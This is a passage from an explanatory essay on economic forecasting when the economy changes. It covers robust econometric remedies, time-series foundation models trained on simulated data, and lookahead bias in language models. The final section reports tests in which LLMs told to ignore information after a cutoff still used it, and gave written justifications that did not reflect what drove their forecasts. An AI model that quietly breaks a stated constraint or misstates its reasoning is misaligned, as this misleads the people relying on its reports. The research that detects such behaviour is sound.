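Nobody knows s and d, and estimating them relies on the same scarce data. Rossi describes a method from Pesaran and Timmermann that avoids this problem by making a forecast with each of many window lengths and averaging the results. It has worked well in practice.

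### Remedies and what they cost

Stock and Watson estimated sixteen models on data up to the end of 1978 and compared their forecasts one month ahead over the following fifteen years. Rolling windows of ten or twenty years typically did no better than re-estimating the model each month on all the data so far, although theory might suggest that most economic forecasters should use short windows. The relations were changing, but apparently too slowly, or too faintly against the noise, for dropping old data to help. Never updating the model occasionally worked very badly.

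Intercept correction is an older and quicker remedy. The forecaster adds the latest error to the next forecast. In the inflation example, the old model's forecast is too low each quarter by 2 points plus that quarter's shock. Adding the previous quarter's error removes the 2 points but brings in the previous quarter's shock, so the remaining error is e(t) − e(t−1). The bias disappears after one quarter, but the variance of the error doubles from s² to 2s². Averaging the last four errors would raise the variance by only 25%, but the correction would take four quarters to work fully.

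This is the same as differencing the estimated model. In the example, the corrected forecast equals last quarter's inflation plus half of its latest change. The long-run average is no longer in the formula, so a shift in it can't cause a lasting error. When Clements and Hendry differenced their failed model of the British money stock, keeping the same estimated coefficients, the forecasts were no longer biased.

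Castle and colleagues compare these devices to insurance. In the example, they add error in quiet times but reduce it after the shift. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1 point, the original model has a mean squared error of 1 in quiet times and 5 after the shift. The corrected model has an error of 2 in quiet times and, once the correction takes hold, 2 after the shift. The "same as last quarter" forecast settles at 1.33 in both cases, so it has less error than the corrected model here.

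Whether this protection improves forecasts depends on what the economy does next. Castle and colleagues tested a range of methods on British data around the Great Recession, forecasting annual GDP growth one quarter ahead and unemployment one year ahead. The table gives the root mean square forecast error (RMSFE) in percentage points.

| Method | GDP growth, 2008–2011 | Unemployment, 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|
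| VAR | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| The same VAR, differenced | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Same as last period | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Average of all methods | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Average growth collapsed, and differencing nearly halved the VAR's errors. Unemployment did not shift in the same way. It rose only from 5.5% to 8% although output fell by 6%, and differencing made its forecasts worse. The samples are tiny, with 14 quarters or fewer for growth and six years for unemployment. But Castle and colleagues found that the robust methods also forecast unemployment more accurately in 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, when it did shift.

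The choice of method also depends on how often the forecaster can restart from new data. Clements and Hendry cite a comparison of the Norwegian central bank's model with a rule that extrapolates the latest change. Over a single run of twelve quarters, the bank's model was the most accurate and the extrapolation the least. When the researchers split the same twelve quarters into three shorter runs, each starting from new data, the extrapolation was the most accurate. Its errors grow quickly as it forecasts further ahead, but each restart can correct for recent shifts.

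#### Letting the coefficients move

A model with time-varying parameters allows for gradual change. After each new observation, it adjusts its estimates by a fraction of the latest error, and the fraction depends on how fast the modeller believes the economy is changing relative to the noise. Suppose the model estimates a simple average, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the true average moves each period by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best fraction is then about 5%. That works for slow drift, but after a sudden shift of 4 points the estimate would still be about 2 points off fourteen periods later. A larger fraction would catch up sooner but react more to noise when the economy is stable. In Stock and Watson's comparison, models of this type that used a second series as a predictor had the smallest errors in only 10% of the 5,700 pairs of series, and the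 versions that adapted fastest were rarely the best.

Regime-switching models store several sets of parameters, for example one for expansions and one for recessions, and estimate from each new figure which set currently applies. If an old regime returns, the model can adapt within a period or two because it already stores the average for that regime. However, the modeller must fix the list of regimes in advance. Tabor, in *Fixed Models in a Changing World*, objects that a fixed list of repeating regimes rules out changes nobody could have foreseen. The models that Tabor and Roman Frydman propose instead let future parameters move anywhere within stated bounds. This better reflects what forecasters know, but it gives them a range of defensible forecasts rather than a single best one.

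#### Combining forecasts

Another approach is to use many unstable models and hope that they fail at different times. Stock gives an example from forecasts of US growth a year ahead. From 1971 to 1984, adding the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates to a simple model cut its mean squared error by 52%. From 1985 to 1999, adding the same gap multiplied the error by 2.5. Adding house prices instead made forecasts slightly worse in the earlier period and slightly better in the later one. In hindsight, the forecaster should have switched from the interest rate gap to house prices in 1985. But switching in real time to whichever model has done best over the past two years performs poorly, because it often picks a model that was merely lucky.

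Averaging forecasts from several models avoids having to choose one. Stock reports that the instability in US data has mostly been specific to each predictor, so much of it averages out, and that combined forecasts have done well. In the British tests, the average of all methods never came first or second, but it was never far behind. Averaging fails when the models share a fault. If ten models all forecast that inflation will return to 2% and it settles at 6%, their average will also be too low.

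### What a neural network can and cannot learn

Most of these remedies are simple calculations on recent data, and a neural network that reads a series can learn to do them. A "same as last period" forecast copies the final input. A rolling average is a weighted sum of the inputs, and so is the differenced model in the inflation example, which needs only the last two values. Many forecasting networks have a version of the correction built in, subtracting the recent average from the series before processing it and adding it back to the output. A network with a memory can also learn to adjust quickly after some errors and slowly after others, or to recognise a regime that resembles an earlier one. Averaging several networks is standard practice.

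A network trained on thousands of series has an advantage over an econometrician with one. It can learn from all of them how often three large forecast errors in a row have meant a lasting shift, and so better judge when guarding against a shift is worthwhile. It will learn this only if breaks occur in its training data, which is one reason developers add artificial series containing them. What it learns must also apply to the series it forecasts. Web traffic may jump and fall back far more often than inflation does, so a network trained on web traffic could misclassify a lasting shift in inflation as a temporary spike. There is little theory to settle whether such learning will transfer. Rossi noted in 2021 that the theoretical properties of many machine-learning methods were unknown even for ordinary time series, let alone unstable ones.

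No method can predict a break that has left no trace in its data. Two economies could have identical histories up to today, yet inflation next quarter could be 2% in one and 6% in the other. A forecasting program would receive the same inputs for both, so it would have to give the same forecast, which would be wrong by at least 2 percentage points in one of them. A larger network or a longer history of the same kind would not change this. If the program is given the frequency of such jumps, say one quarter in fifty, it can usefully assign a suitable probability to 6%, but it still can't predict which quarter will have the jump.

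For the same reason, Clements and Hendry conclude that no test on past data can reveal whether a model will fail because of a future shift. In their money example, the missing variable was the interest rate on current accounts, which had always been zero before 1984. An algorithm could not have learned from the earlier figures that this rate mattered, because it had never varied.

However, the law that allowed the change was public, and someone who had read it could have adjusted the model. Castle and colleagues list six requirements for forecasting a break: it must be predictable, relevant information must exist, the forecaster must have that information in time, the model must already be able to use it, there must be a workable way to choose the right model, and the forecast must be accurate enough to be useful. They suggest looking beyond economic statistics to legislation, wars, natural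 disasters, web searches and prediction markets. Even a forecaster who knows that a shift is coming has to estimate its size, often with no earlier example to go by.

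## Can a model make up for scarce history with borrowed or simulated data?

In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, McDonald and Shalizi (2022) tested whether a century or two of data would be enough to estimate a model's parameters if the economy never had a structural break and the forecaster already knew all its equations. They used the Smets–Wouters model, a DSGE model that economists widely use as a baseline for the United States. It describes seven quarterly series, including output growth, inflation and the interest rate, and they estimated 36 of its parameters.

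They fitted the model to US data, treated the result as the truth, and used it to generate artificial histories in which the rules never changed. They refitted the model to the first 25 years of a history, then to 30 years, and so on up to 275, each time forecasting the next 1,000 quarters. They repeated this 100 times. The search for the best fit even started from the true parameter values, an advantage no real forecaster has.

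Forecasts improved over roughly the first 100 years of data, then levelled off slightly below the accuracy of forecasts made with the true parameters. Many parameters were estimated accurately, but others settled on wrong values or never settled. The estimated response of labour supply to wages was about 93% too low. Even 275 years of data held almost no information about how closely wages follow past inflation. McDonald and Shalizi conclude that reliable estimates would take thousands of years of data from an unchanging economy.

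Different parameters can produce nearly the same data. For example, wages may adjust slowly because contracts run for years or because contracts follow last year's inflation, and the wage data look much the same either way. Someone can forecast next quarter's wages without knowing the cause, but a minister who wants to ban contracts tied to inflation needs to know which explanation is right.

The fitting procedure may also have caused some of the failure. The surface it searches has many flat stretches and false optima, and McDonald and Shalizi could not explain why their estimates from US data differed from Smets and Wouters's published ones. It is hard to tell how much a better search would help.

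Their second test used real data with the labels mixed up, so the model might get hours worked in place of investment, and inflation in place of wages. They fitted the model to each of the 5,039 wrong orderings of the seven series, using 200 quarters of data, and forecast the next 51 quarters. About 38% of the wrong orderings produced more accurate forecasts than the right one on one measure of squared error, and 51% did on another.

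This result is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds. The 51 test quarters run from 2006 to 2018, and the correctly labelled model kept forecasting a much stronger recovery from the Great Recession than occurred. After a location shift, a model with the right causes can easily forecast worse than one with the wrong causes. On the 200 quarters used for fitting, no wrong ordering beat the right one, but 19% of the wrong orderings came within 10% of its score, so half a century of data provided only weak evidence about which series was which.

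### More coefficients than months

Some financial economists have fitted very large models to even smaller samples. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, forecast monthly US stock market returns from 15 familiar predictors, such as the dividend yield and interest rates. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random nonlinear combinations, then fitted a regression to as little as 12 months of data.

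Textbooks warn against using more coefficients than observations, because infinitely many sets of coefficients then fit the past perfectly and most of them forecast badly. Kelly and co-authors chose the set with the smallest coefficients. A strategy that traded on the forecasts did better as the number of combinations grew, which seemed to show that large models can learn from very short histories.

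Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, replied by working out what such a regression actually does. Call the returns in the 12 months R₁ to R₁₂. However many combinations go in, the forecast is

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₁₂R₁₂

where the weight on each month depends on how closely the predictors in that month resemble today's. Dividend yields and interest rates move slowly, so within a single year the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The forecast is therefore an average of the past year's returns with more weight on recent months. Traders call this momentum, and they need no regression to do it. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so the strategy takes smaller positions in turbulent markets.

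Momentum of this kind happened to be profitable in the historical data. Nagel then ran the same method on artificial data in which returns tended to reverse, and it still produced a momentum strategy, which did poorly. Twelve observations were too few to override the method's default of momentum. This explains the trading results without any learning from the 15 predictors. Nagel's argument concerns this application more than the mathematical theory that larger models can forecast better if their coefficients are properly restrained.

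### What borrowing can add

Statisticians have long improved estimates from short samples by pulling them towards a sensible default value. The two main ways to make up for scarce economic data extend this idea. One is to train a network on other series first, so that it learns general patterns, such as trends and seasonal swings, that it can apply to the new one. The other is to simulate histories from a theory and train the network on those.

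A small example shows when borrowing data from other countries helps. Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate a country's average growth rate from n independent quarterly readings, with noise of 3 percentage points. Average growth in other countries is known, and countries typically differ from it by 1 point. The best estimate gives the country's own data a weight of n/(n + 9), where 9 is 3²/1², so the information from abroad counts for as much as nine quarters of the country's own history. The table gives the expected squared error for different gaps between this country's true average and the average elsewhere.

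| Quarters of own data | Own data only | Borrowing, country differs by 1 point | Borrowing, country differs by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.25 |
| 36 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 0.030 | 0.029 | 0.042 |

With nine quarters of data, borrowing from other countries halves the error for a typical country but more than quadruples it for an unusual one. With 300 independent quarters, borrowing makes little difference. Macroeconomists have about 300 quarters, but for slow-moving averages these can hold as little information as 16 independent ones, which is much closer to the nine-quarter case.

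A simulator fitted to 50 quarters of data contains only the information in those quarters plus whatever its designers assumed. Running it for a million simulated years lets a network learn the simulator's behaviour more exactly, but adds no information about the economy.

### Networks trained on other series

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-million-parameter time-series foundation model from Amazon that can forecast several related series together. Public data collections consist mostly of single series, so its makers generated related ones. They drew random series and linked them by random rules, so that some moved together and others followed after a delay. None of these rules came from economics. During training, the model had to infer from each history which series helped to predict others, and it does the same with new data without changing its parameters.

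Chen and Wang point out that a network of this type can respond to recent events even though its parameters are fixed, because the weight it gives each past date depends on the data it receives. They add that this does not replace a model of how the underlying process changes.

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 110 components of German consumer prices between 2021 and 2025. When it forecast each component separately, it was about as accurate as standard statistical methods. When it forecast related products together, such as all foods, it had smaller errors than the best standard method in most cases, both three and twelve months ahead. The standard methods tested forecast each component separately, so some of the gain may come from pooling related prices, which older techniques can also do.

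One such technique is the Bayesian VAR, a VAR that pulls its coefficients towards simple defaults, such as next month looking like this month. Pablo Guerron-Quintana, a Boston College economist who helped make Chronos-2, and his co-authors compared that model with a Bayesian VAR on monthly US data. As Carriero and colleagues summarise the results, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its lead was widest in crises, when structural breaks made the linear VAR unreliable. Training Chronos-2 further on the short US sample made most of its forecasts worse, seemingly because the network lost useful general patterns as it fitted the quirks of a few decades.

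The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has much more macroeconomic data to train on. Its economists built BISTRO by taking a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and training it further on this data. In *Introducing BISTRO*, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say the model's main advantage is that it can make both ordinary forecasts and conditional ones, such as inflation given an assumed path for other variables. The BIS's article *BISTRO* (2026) reports a test on the inflation surge of 2021. BISTRO correctly forecast that high inflation would persist, while standard benchmarks projected a return to the old average.

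That forecast would have been useful to central banks in 2021. But simply repeating last year's inflation also forecasts persistence, and that rule would have missed the fall in 2023. We should credit a model with identifying a lasting shift only if it also identifies temporary ones, and one episode can't test both. Carriero and colleagues add that neither BISTRO nor the Chronos-2 comparison fully rules out lookahead bias, the inflated accuracy that results when a model's training data include the outcomes it is forecasting.

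#### A test on invented series

*Foundation or Formula* tests TimesFM-3, Google's latest model, on 7,200 series simulated from nine known processes. The network can't have memorised these series, although its training included artificial series that may resemble them. Over 12 steps, TimesFM-3's average error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for each process, while every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on at least one process. Most of the worst classical failures came on seasonal data with only two years of history, too short for the automatic methods to estimate a seasonal pattern. Pretraining ought to help make up for this kind of missing history. With four or more years of one type of seasonal data, the classical method ARIMA, which forecasts a series from its own past values and past errors, was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3.

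One of the nine processes had a structural break 70% of the way through the history, a jump ten times the size of the noise. TimesFM-3 adapted slightly better than the classical methods, and its uncertainty estimates were more accurate. The classical methods treated the jump as ordinary volatility, so the ranges that should have contained 80% of outcomes contained 97% or more. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83–89%. However, all the methods had data from after the break, and the test didn't require them to forecast one.

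The network also made a strange error on a series that had grown and then levelled off near 200. It forecast a fall to 128 after 48 steps, but the series stayed level. Chronos-2 made the same kind of error, and the cause is unknown.

The advantage disappeared on real data. The same study forecast 101 US monthly series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. The average scaled error was 0.540 for ARIMA and 0.607 for TimesFM-3, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A few large misses raised TimesFM-3's average. For example, after the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in 2024, its forecasts continued the decline much too far. All 101 forecasts started from the same month, so they amount to far fewer than 101 independent trials.

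### Training again every month

Before building their own foundation model, Carriero and colleagues compared several others with standard methods. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), they found that hybrids of econometric and foundation models forecast better than either kind alone, and that training large networks further on macroeconomic series helped little. They therefore made their own network, MACROCAST, a hybrid and kept it very small, with one million parameters.

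They trained it in two stages. The first used about ten million artificial series and no real data. Some of the series had trends and seasonal cycles, some had sudden steps or isolated spikes, and some switched between two regimes with different averages and volatility. The network learned to predict the rest of each series from its start, up to 60 steps ahead. This stage took 28 hours on one graphics processor and had to be done only once.

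The second stage starts again from that network for every monthly data vintage. Carriero and colleagues fit several econometric models to the US figures in that vintage:

- a factor model, in which up to three hidden factors drive all the series
- Bayesian VARs, in which the series affect one another over time
- a separate autoregression for each series, which predicts it from its own recent values

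They simulate economies of 400 months from each. They also cut the real record into blocks of two to eight years and rejoin them in random order. This gives 2,100 panels, 900 of them made of real blocks. The network trains on random pieces of these panels for nine minutes, then forecasts. A forecast dated 2007 therefore uses no figure published later.

The test covers 123 monthly series and about 300 starting dates from August 1999 to December 2024. The benchmark is a simple autoregression that predicts each series from its latest value. For each series, Carriero and colleagues divide a model's root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) by the benchmark's, so a ratio below one means the model is more accurate than the benchmark. The table gives the median ratio across all series.

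| Model | Current month | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.029 |

If the simple autoregression typically missed by one percentage point a month ahead, MACROCAST would miss by 0.97. The difference almost disappears a year ahead. Still, MACROCAST beat the autoregression on about 86% of series one month ahead and about 75% twelve months ahead, and it was rarely much worse on the rest. The Bayesian VAR beat the autoregression on 53% of series one month ahead and 17% twelve months ahead.

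For some series the gains were much larger. On payroll employment, MACROCAST's ratio was 0.747 one month ahead and 0.900 a year ahead. The Bayesian VAR reached 0.855 at one month, so it achieved more than half of MACROCAST's one-month improvement without a neural network. For the unemployment rate one month ahead, the Bayesian VAR did much better than MACROCAST, at 0.814 against 0.958. Gains generally shrank at longer horizons except in housing, where Chronos-2's errors were 12% below the benchmark's at one month and 24% below at twelve.

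MACROCAST trains on artificial economies generated by the same types of models it was compared with, yet it usually forecast better than they did. The most likely explanation is the familiar benefit of combining forecasts, since training on several simulators at once keeps the network from fully adopting the faults of any one. The competing models also had a handicap. The Bayesian VAR's error in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate a month ahead was 56% larger than the benchmark's, which Carriero and colleagues attribute to how they transformed the series to make it stationary.

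The gains were concentrated in periods of upheaval, especially the recession of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. In the calm mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019, the simple autoregression was hard to beat. But MACROCAST did not do well in every upheaval. It lost badly on the Federal Reserve's interest rate in 2022 and 2023, when the rate climbed steadily, and it trailed on unemployment from 2022 to 2024.

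All these results exclude forecasts for January to June 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Leaving them out is defensible, because errors in those months were so large that they could have outweighed those from the other 25 years. But the results therefore provide no evidence about the most severe shock in the sample. The designers may also have introduced some hindsight. They kept later data out of the network, but when they put sudden steps and changing volatility into its artificial series in 2026, they knew about the 2008 financial crisis.

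The networks do best at nowcasting, which is also where human forecasters have the most information. At the Czech National Bank, model nowcasts had an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's own economists, a difference too small to matter in practice. A model that only matches the economists could still save them work, but it would not improve the bank's view of the economy.

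### Ten million simulated quarters

Chib and colleagues rely much more heavily on economic theory. They fitted a version of the Smets–Wouters model to the 50 quarters from 1947 to 1959. They then drew 10,000 sets of plausible parameters, rather than keeping a single best estimate, and ran the model for 1,000 quarters with each set, producing ten million simulated quarters. They also let the size of shocks vary over time and made extreme shocks more common than a bell curve would, so that the simulations would contain crises.

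Next they turned the numbers into something like words by dividing each variable's range into ten bins, each holding about a tenth of the training data. Inflation in a given quarter, for example, becomes the number of its bin, counted from lowest to highest. For each variable, a small transformer with about 52,500 parameters takes the bins of all seven variables over the past four quarters and gives a probability for each of that variable's bins in the next quarter.

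Chib and colleagues mixed real and simulated data in training, with 10% of every batch coming from real data between 1960 and 2017 and 90% from the simulator. The usual procedure would be to train on the simulations first and on real data afterwards, but they argue that 231 real quarters would barely change a network already trained on ten million simulated ones.

They tested the networks on the 31 later quarters against a VAR with four quarters of history. Random guessing would pick the right bin about three times in 31. The next table converts the results in the August 2026 version of their paper into numbers of quarters and typical probabilities.

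| Variable | Right bin, VAR | Right bin, transformer | Probability on the right bin, VAR | Probability on the right bin, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | 2 of 31 | 4 of 31 | 3% | 10% |
| Inflation | 6 of 31 | 6 of 31 | 2% | 13% |
| Interest rate | 15 of 31 | 22 of 31 | 20% | 42% |
| Hours worked | 25 of 31 | 25 of 31 | 63% | 50% |

(The probabilities are geometric averages, which punish a forecaster severely for calling something nearly impossible that then happens.)

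The transformer succeeded most clearly on the interest rate. On inflation, it found the right bin no more often than the VAR, but it was far less overconfident when wrong. On output growth, it did no better than a forecast giving every bin a 10% chance, and the VAR did worse. Chib and colleagues did not report results for a rule that repeated the previous quarter's bin. Such a rule could be hard to beat on the interest rate, which stayed near zero for about two years of the test.

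The test period includes the inflation surge that began in 2021, but Chib and colleagues give no separate score for it. Their bins also could not have captured its full size, because all inflation above the top boundary falls into one bin. A forecast of moderately high inflation would therefore score the same as a forecast of the highest inflation in 40 years.

To see how much the theory contributed, Chib and colleagues reversed the mixture to 90% real data and 10% simulated. The interest rate score fell from 22 quarters to 18, and the inflation score from 6 to 5. The probability on the right inflation bin fell from 13% to 11%, close to what guessing would give. So the simulations helped keep the networks from memorising a short history. But for hours worked, the transformer's probabilities improved with less theory, and they suspect that the simulator models that variable poorly.

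These differences are small enough to be partly luck. With a deeper network and the mixture back at 90% simulated data, inflation hits rose from 6 to 9 and hits on hours worked fell from 25 to 22. If the two networks' hits are independent, a gap between hit rates of 20% and 30% would reach two standard errors only after about 148 quarters, or 37 years.

### Whose assumptions?

Nine in ten of the transformer's training examples came from a simulator fitted to US economic data from 1947 to 1959. Chib and colleagues used 350 numbers from those 50 quarters to estimate 50 parameters and another 400 hidden quantities, such as the volatility of each shock in each quarter. This is possible only because the theory and the prior beliefs about its parameters supply the information missing from the data. McDonald and Shalizi could not recover all of a similar model's parameters even from 1,100 quarters.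 Drawing 10,000 sets of parameters reflects this uncertainty, but all of them are used in the same equations.

The network can learn only about the kinds of trouble those equations can produce. The Smets–Wouters model has seven types of shock, to things such as productivity, government spending and the mark-ups that firms charge. It has no banks, so none of the ten million simulated quarters contains a bank run. Its crises are unusually large versions of ordinary shocks, and they fade according to the same equations. Within each simulated history, the central bank follows one rule for 250 years, and long-run average inflation stays constant. The histories therefore contain volatile periods but no location shifts, the breaks that harm forecasts most.

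MACROCAST's first stage has many sudden steps and regime changes, but these follow no economic logic, so an inflation rate is as likely to jump as anything else. Its second stage adds economic patterns through mostly linear models with fixed coefficients. Chronos-2 rests on the assumption that relations among economic series can be inferred from recent history in the same way as relations among any other series. BISTRO's training on the BIS collection helps most if economies resemble one another, and an unusual economy could fall in the last column of the borrowing table.

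None of these assumptions is unreasonable, and forecasters who use no simulator make assumptions too. A VAR, for example, assumes that relations between variables are linear and constant. Simulators at least make their assumptions easy to inspect. A finance ministry that doubts a forecast could ask how many of the training histories have inflation rising from 2% to 8% within two years. If none do, a low forecast probability of such a rise mostly reflects the designers' choices. The ministry could then have the network retrained on a simulator that includes banks, or a central bank that changes its rule, and compare the forecasts. If two reasonable simulators lead to very different forecasts, there is probably too little historical data to tell which is right.

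## Do language models forecast the economy or remember it?

Economic statistics are scarce, but writing about the economy is plentiful. Newspapers report crises as they happen, and economists argue about the causes for decades. Large language models train on this text, and some researchers argue that forecasting will improve more from these models than from ever larger models of numerical time series.

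They start by arguing that a series of figures shows a change of regime only once the figures move, but text can describe the cause beforehand. For example, the law behind the 1984 jump in Britain's money stock was public before the jump happened. In February 2020, US price data showed decades of low inflation, while news reports described a virus spreading in Wuhan, possible lockdowns and Western firms' dependence on Chinese suppliers. A reader could have reasoned that lockdowns would cut production, governments would respond with stimulus, and strong demand for scarce goods would raise prices.

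Such a forecaster first uses the text to estimate the probability of each regime, then forecasts the outcome within each. Suppose inflation is 2% in the present regime and would be 6% in another, which begins in 2% of quarters. Without news, the best forecast is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 6 = 2.08%. If the news leads the forecaster to raise the probability of a change to 40%, the forecast becomes 3.6%. If 40% is right, using the news cuts the expected squared error from 6.2 to 3.8. If the news is a false alarm and the true probability is still 2%, using it raises the error from 0.3 to 2.6. News therefore helps only if the forecaster can tell real warnings from the many false alarms in newspapers.

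The February 2020 reasoning also sounds convincing partly because everyone knows what happened next. US inflation first fell almost to zero, so someone who expected lockdowns to destroy demand would have looked right for about a year. Professional forecasters read the same news and still missed the surge of 2021. There is some evidence that reading the news helps, though. *LGB+* (2026) compared econometric models, machine learning and a time-series foundation model with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It concluded that when policy shifts change the regime, the survey forecasters' judgement and up-to-date information give them an advantage over purely statistical methods.

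### Forecasting the past

An early experiment seemed to show that language models had this edge too. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, asked Google's language model PaLM to forecast US inflation from dates between 2019 and 2023. In most years its errors were smaller than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. It also forecast a slower return to 2% inflation than the survey did, which proved correct after 2021.

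However, PaLM's training text already covered most of those years. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) lists this experiment among several that dealt with the problem by telling the model not to use later data. An econometrician would instead estimate a model on data up to 2019, make a forecast, add the next quarter and estimate it again. Retraining a large language model for every forecast date would cost far too much, so researchers usually use a single trained model for all the dates.

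Language models' forecasts can have lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the example of Kodak, which on 28 July 2020 announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients. The next day its shares traded up by as much as 318%. Later text used to train a model probably includes reports of both the loan and the jump. If a researcher gives that model the original headline and it predicts a rise, nobody can tell whether the prediction is based on the loan or on those later reports.

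Gao and colleagues describe the bias with a simple model. Let the outcome be m + e, where m is the best possible forecast and e is a surprise that nobody could have foreseen. A contaminated forecast is

m + gLe

where L, between 0 and 1, is how much of this outcome the model has memorised, and g is how far memories enter its forecasts. The forecast then misses by (1 − gL)e. If half the surprise leaks in, the typical miss is halved and the mean squared error falls by three quarters, with no gain in skill. For events after training ends, L is zero and the advantage disappears.

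Telling a language model to ignore information from after a given date does not reliably stop it from recalling that information. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, cited by Gao and colleagues, found that models often reproduce past economic values almost exactly, even when researchers mask identifying details or tell them not to use later data. According to Eliseev and Seleznev, Crane and colleagues found that models asked for past US growth mix figures from different data vintages, so some of the figures differ from those available at the time.

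### Changing the date in the prompt

Eliseev and Seleznev, of the Bank of Russia, devised a test that needs no access to the training data. They give a model the US interest rate, output growth and inflation, tell it today's date, and ask for a forecast one year ahead. They also tell it to use no other knowledge from after an earlier cutoff date. In one example, the prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005 and the cutoff as 15 May 2002. A second prompt keeps the same figures and cutoff but changes today's date to 15 February 2030.

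A model that followed the instruction would use only the three figures and what people knew by May 2002. It would have no specific information about either 2005 or 2030, so its two sets of forecasts should match, apart from random variation.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and growth. They collected 100 answers to each prompt at each of 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. Some differences would arise by chance across 80 comparisons, so they used a stricter threshold. A model failed only if the p-value was below about 0.0006 on at least one date, instead of the usual 0.05. All three models failed on all three variables.

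The forecasts differed most around the financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the true date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. With the 2030 date, they gave more weight to the danger of inflation, and all their forecasts were higher. The figures for May 2021 were fairly similar, but with the true date the models treated them as the start of a recovery and forecast faster growth than with the 2030 date.

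This was often not apparent from the models' written explanations. DeepSeek-V3.1 repeatedly justified its gloomy 2008 forecasts by pointing to the very low interest rate, but when the same rate was dated 2030, it warned about inflation.

A model can fail this test without having used information from after the forecast date. A real forecaster in November 2008 knew that banks were in trouble, but the test rules out that knowledge too, because its cutoff is three years earlier. When Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of answers, they found references to events within those three years but very few to anything later. They therefore ran a second test with the cutoff moved up to the forecast date, and the models failed that as well. The cause could still be what they call context bias, which arises because a model has detailed knowledge of the months around a past date but will lack it for future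 dates unless someone supplies the news. Whether the cause is context bias or the use of later information, a model's past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy.

Some answers explicitly referred to events after the forecast date. A Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

The models were also somewhat sensitive to dates in general. Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the month named in the prompt, even when every date was in the future. Matching the months did not remove the main result, but for figures from February 2025 this sensitivity was about as large as the gap between real and fake dates. All three models date from 2025 and answer without extended reasoning, so anyone who wants to backtest a newer model would have to rerun the tests.

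### Asking for the outcome without the news

Gao and colleagues measure memory more directly. They give Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a date and a company's name and stock ticker, but no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". Their measure, Lookahead Propensity, is the combined probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". For Kodak on the day after the loan, "up" alone had a probability of about 0.9999.

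The timing suggests that the model's confident answers are recalled rather than guessed. Its training data end in December 2023. Before that cutoff, Lookahead Propensity was at least 0.95 for about 23% of company-days and practically zero for 42%. It stayed below 0.0001 for all 7,806 questions about days in 2024. The model's answers about days before the cutoff also predicted returns, although it had no headline to interpret.

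To test whether these memories affect ordinary forecasts, Gao and colleagues had the model rate 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good, neutral or bad for the company's share price. Headlines rated one step better were followed by next-day returns about 0.21 percentage points higher. When Lookahead Propensity was one standard deviation higher, that gap was 0.067 points, or about a third, larger. When the model predicted companies' investment from earnings calls, the corresponding increase was about 12%.

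Gao and colleagues take the absence of this extra effect in 2024 as confirmation, but it is weak evidence because Lookahead Propensity stayed very close to zero all year, with hardly any variation to produce an effect. The extra effect before 2024 might also come partly from famous companies, if their headlines carry more important news. The sudden drop at the cutoff is much harder to explain without memory.

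Memory was also strongest in crisis years. For share prices, average Lookahead Propensity peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, and for company investment it peaked in 2020 and 2008. The fake-date forecasts differed most in these same periods. Crises are the hardest test of a forecaster, but people also write about them most, so a language model is especially likely to have memorised how they ended.

### Models that stop at a date

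Lookahead bias can't arise if the training text ends before the forecast begins. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text collected by its cutoff date.

They also had to teach the models to follow instructions. The usual examples for this can reveal later events, because people or newer models trained on later text write them. To avoid this, they had a modern model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words. A program rejected any that broke this rule.

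They then had the models rate 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, each model rated only the following year's headlines. In the contaminated test, the 2024 model rated all of them with the benefit of hindsight. The clean ratings kept most of the predictive power. A rating one standard deviation better went with a next-day share return 28.3 basis points (0.283 percentage points) higher, compared with 33.0 basis points for the contaminated ratings.

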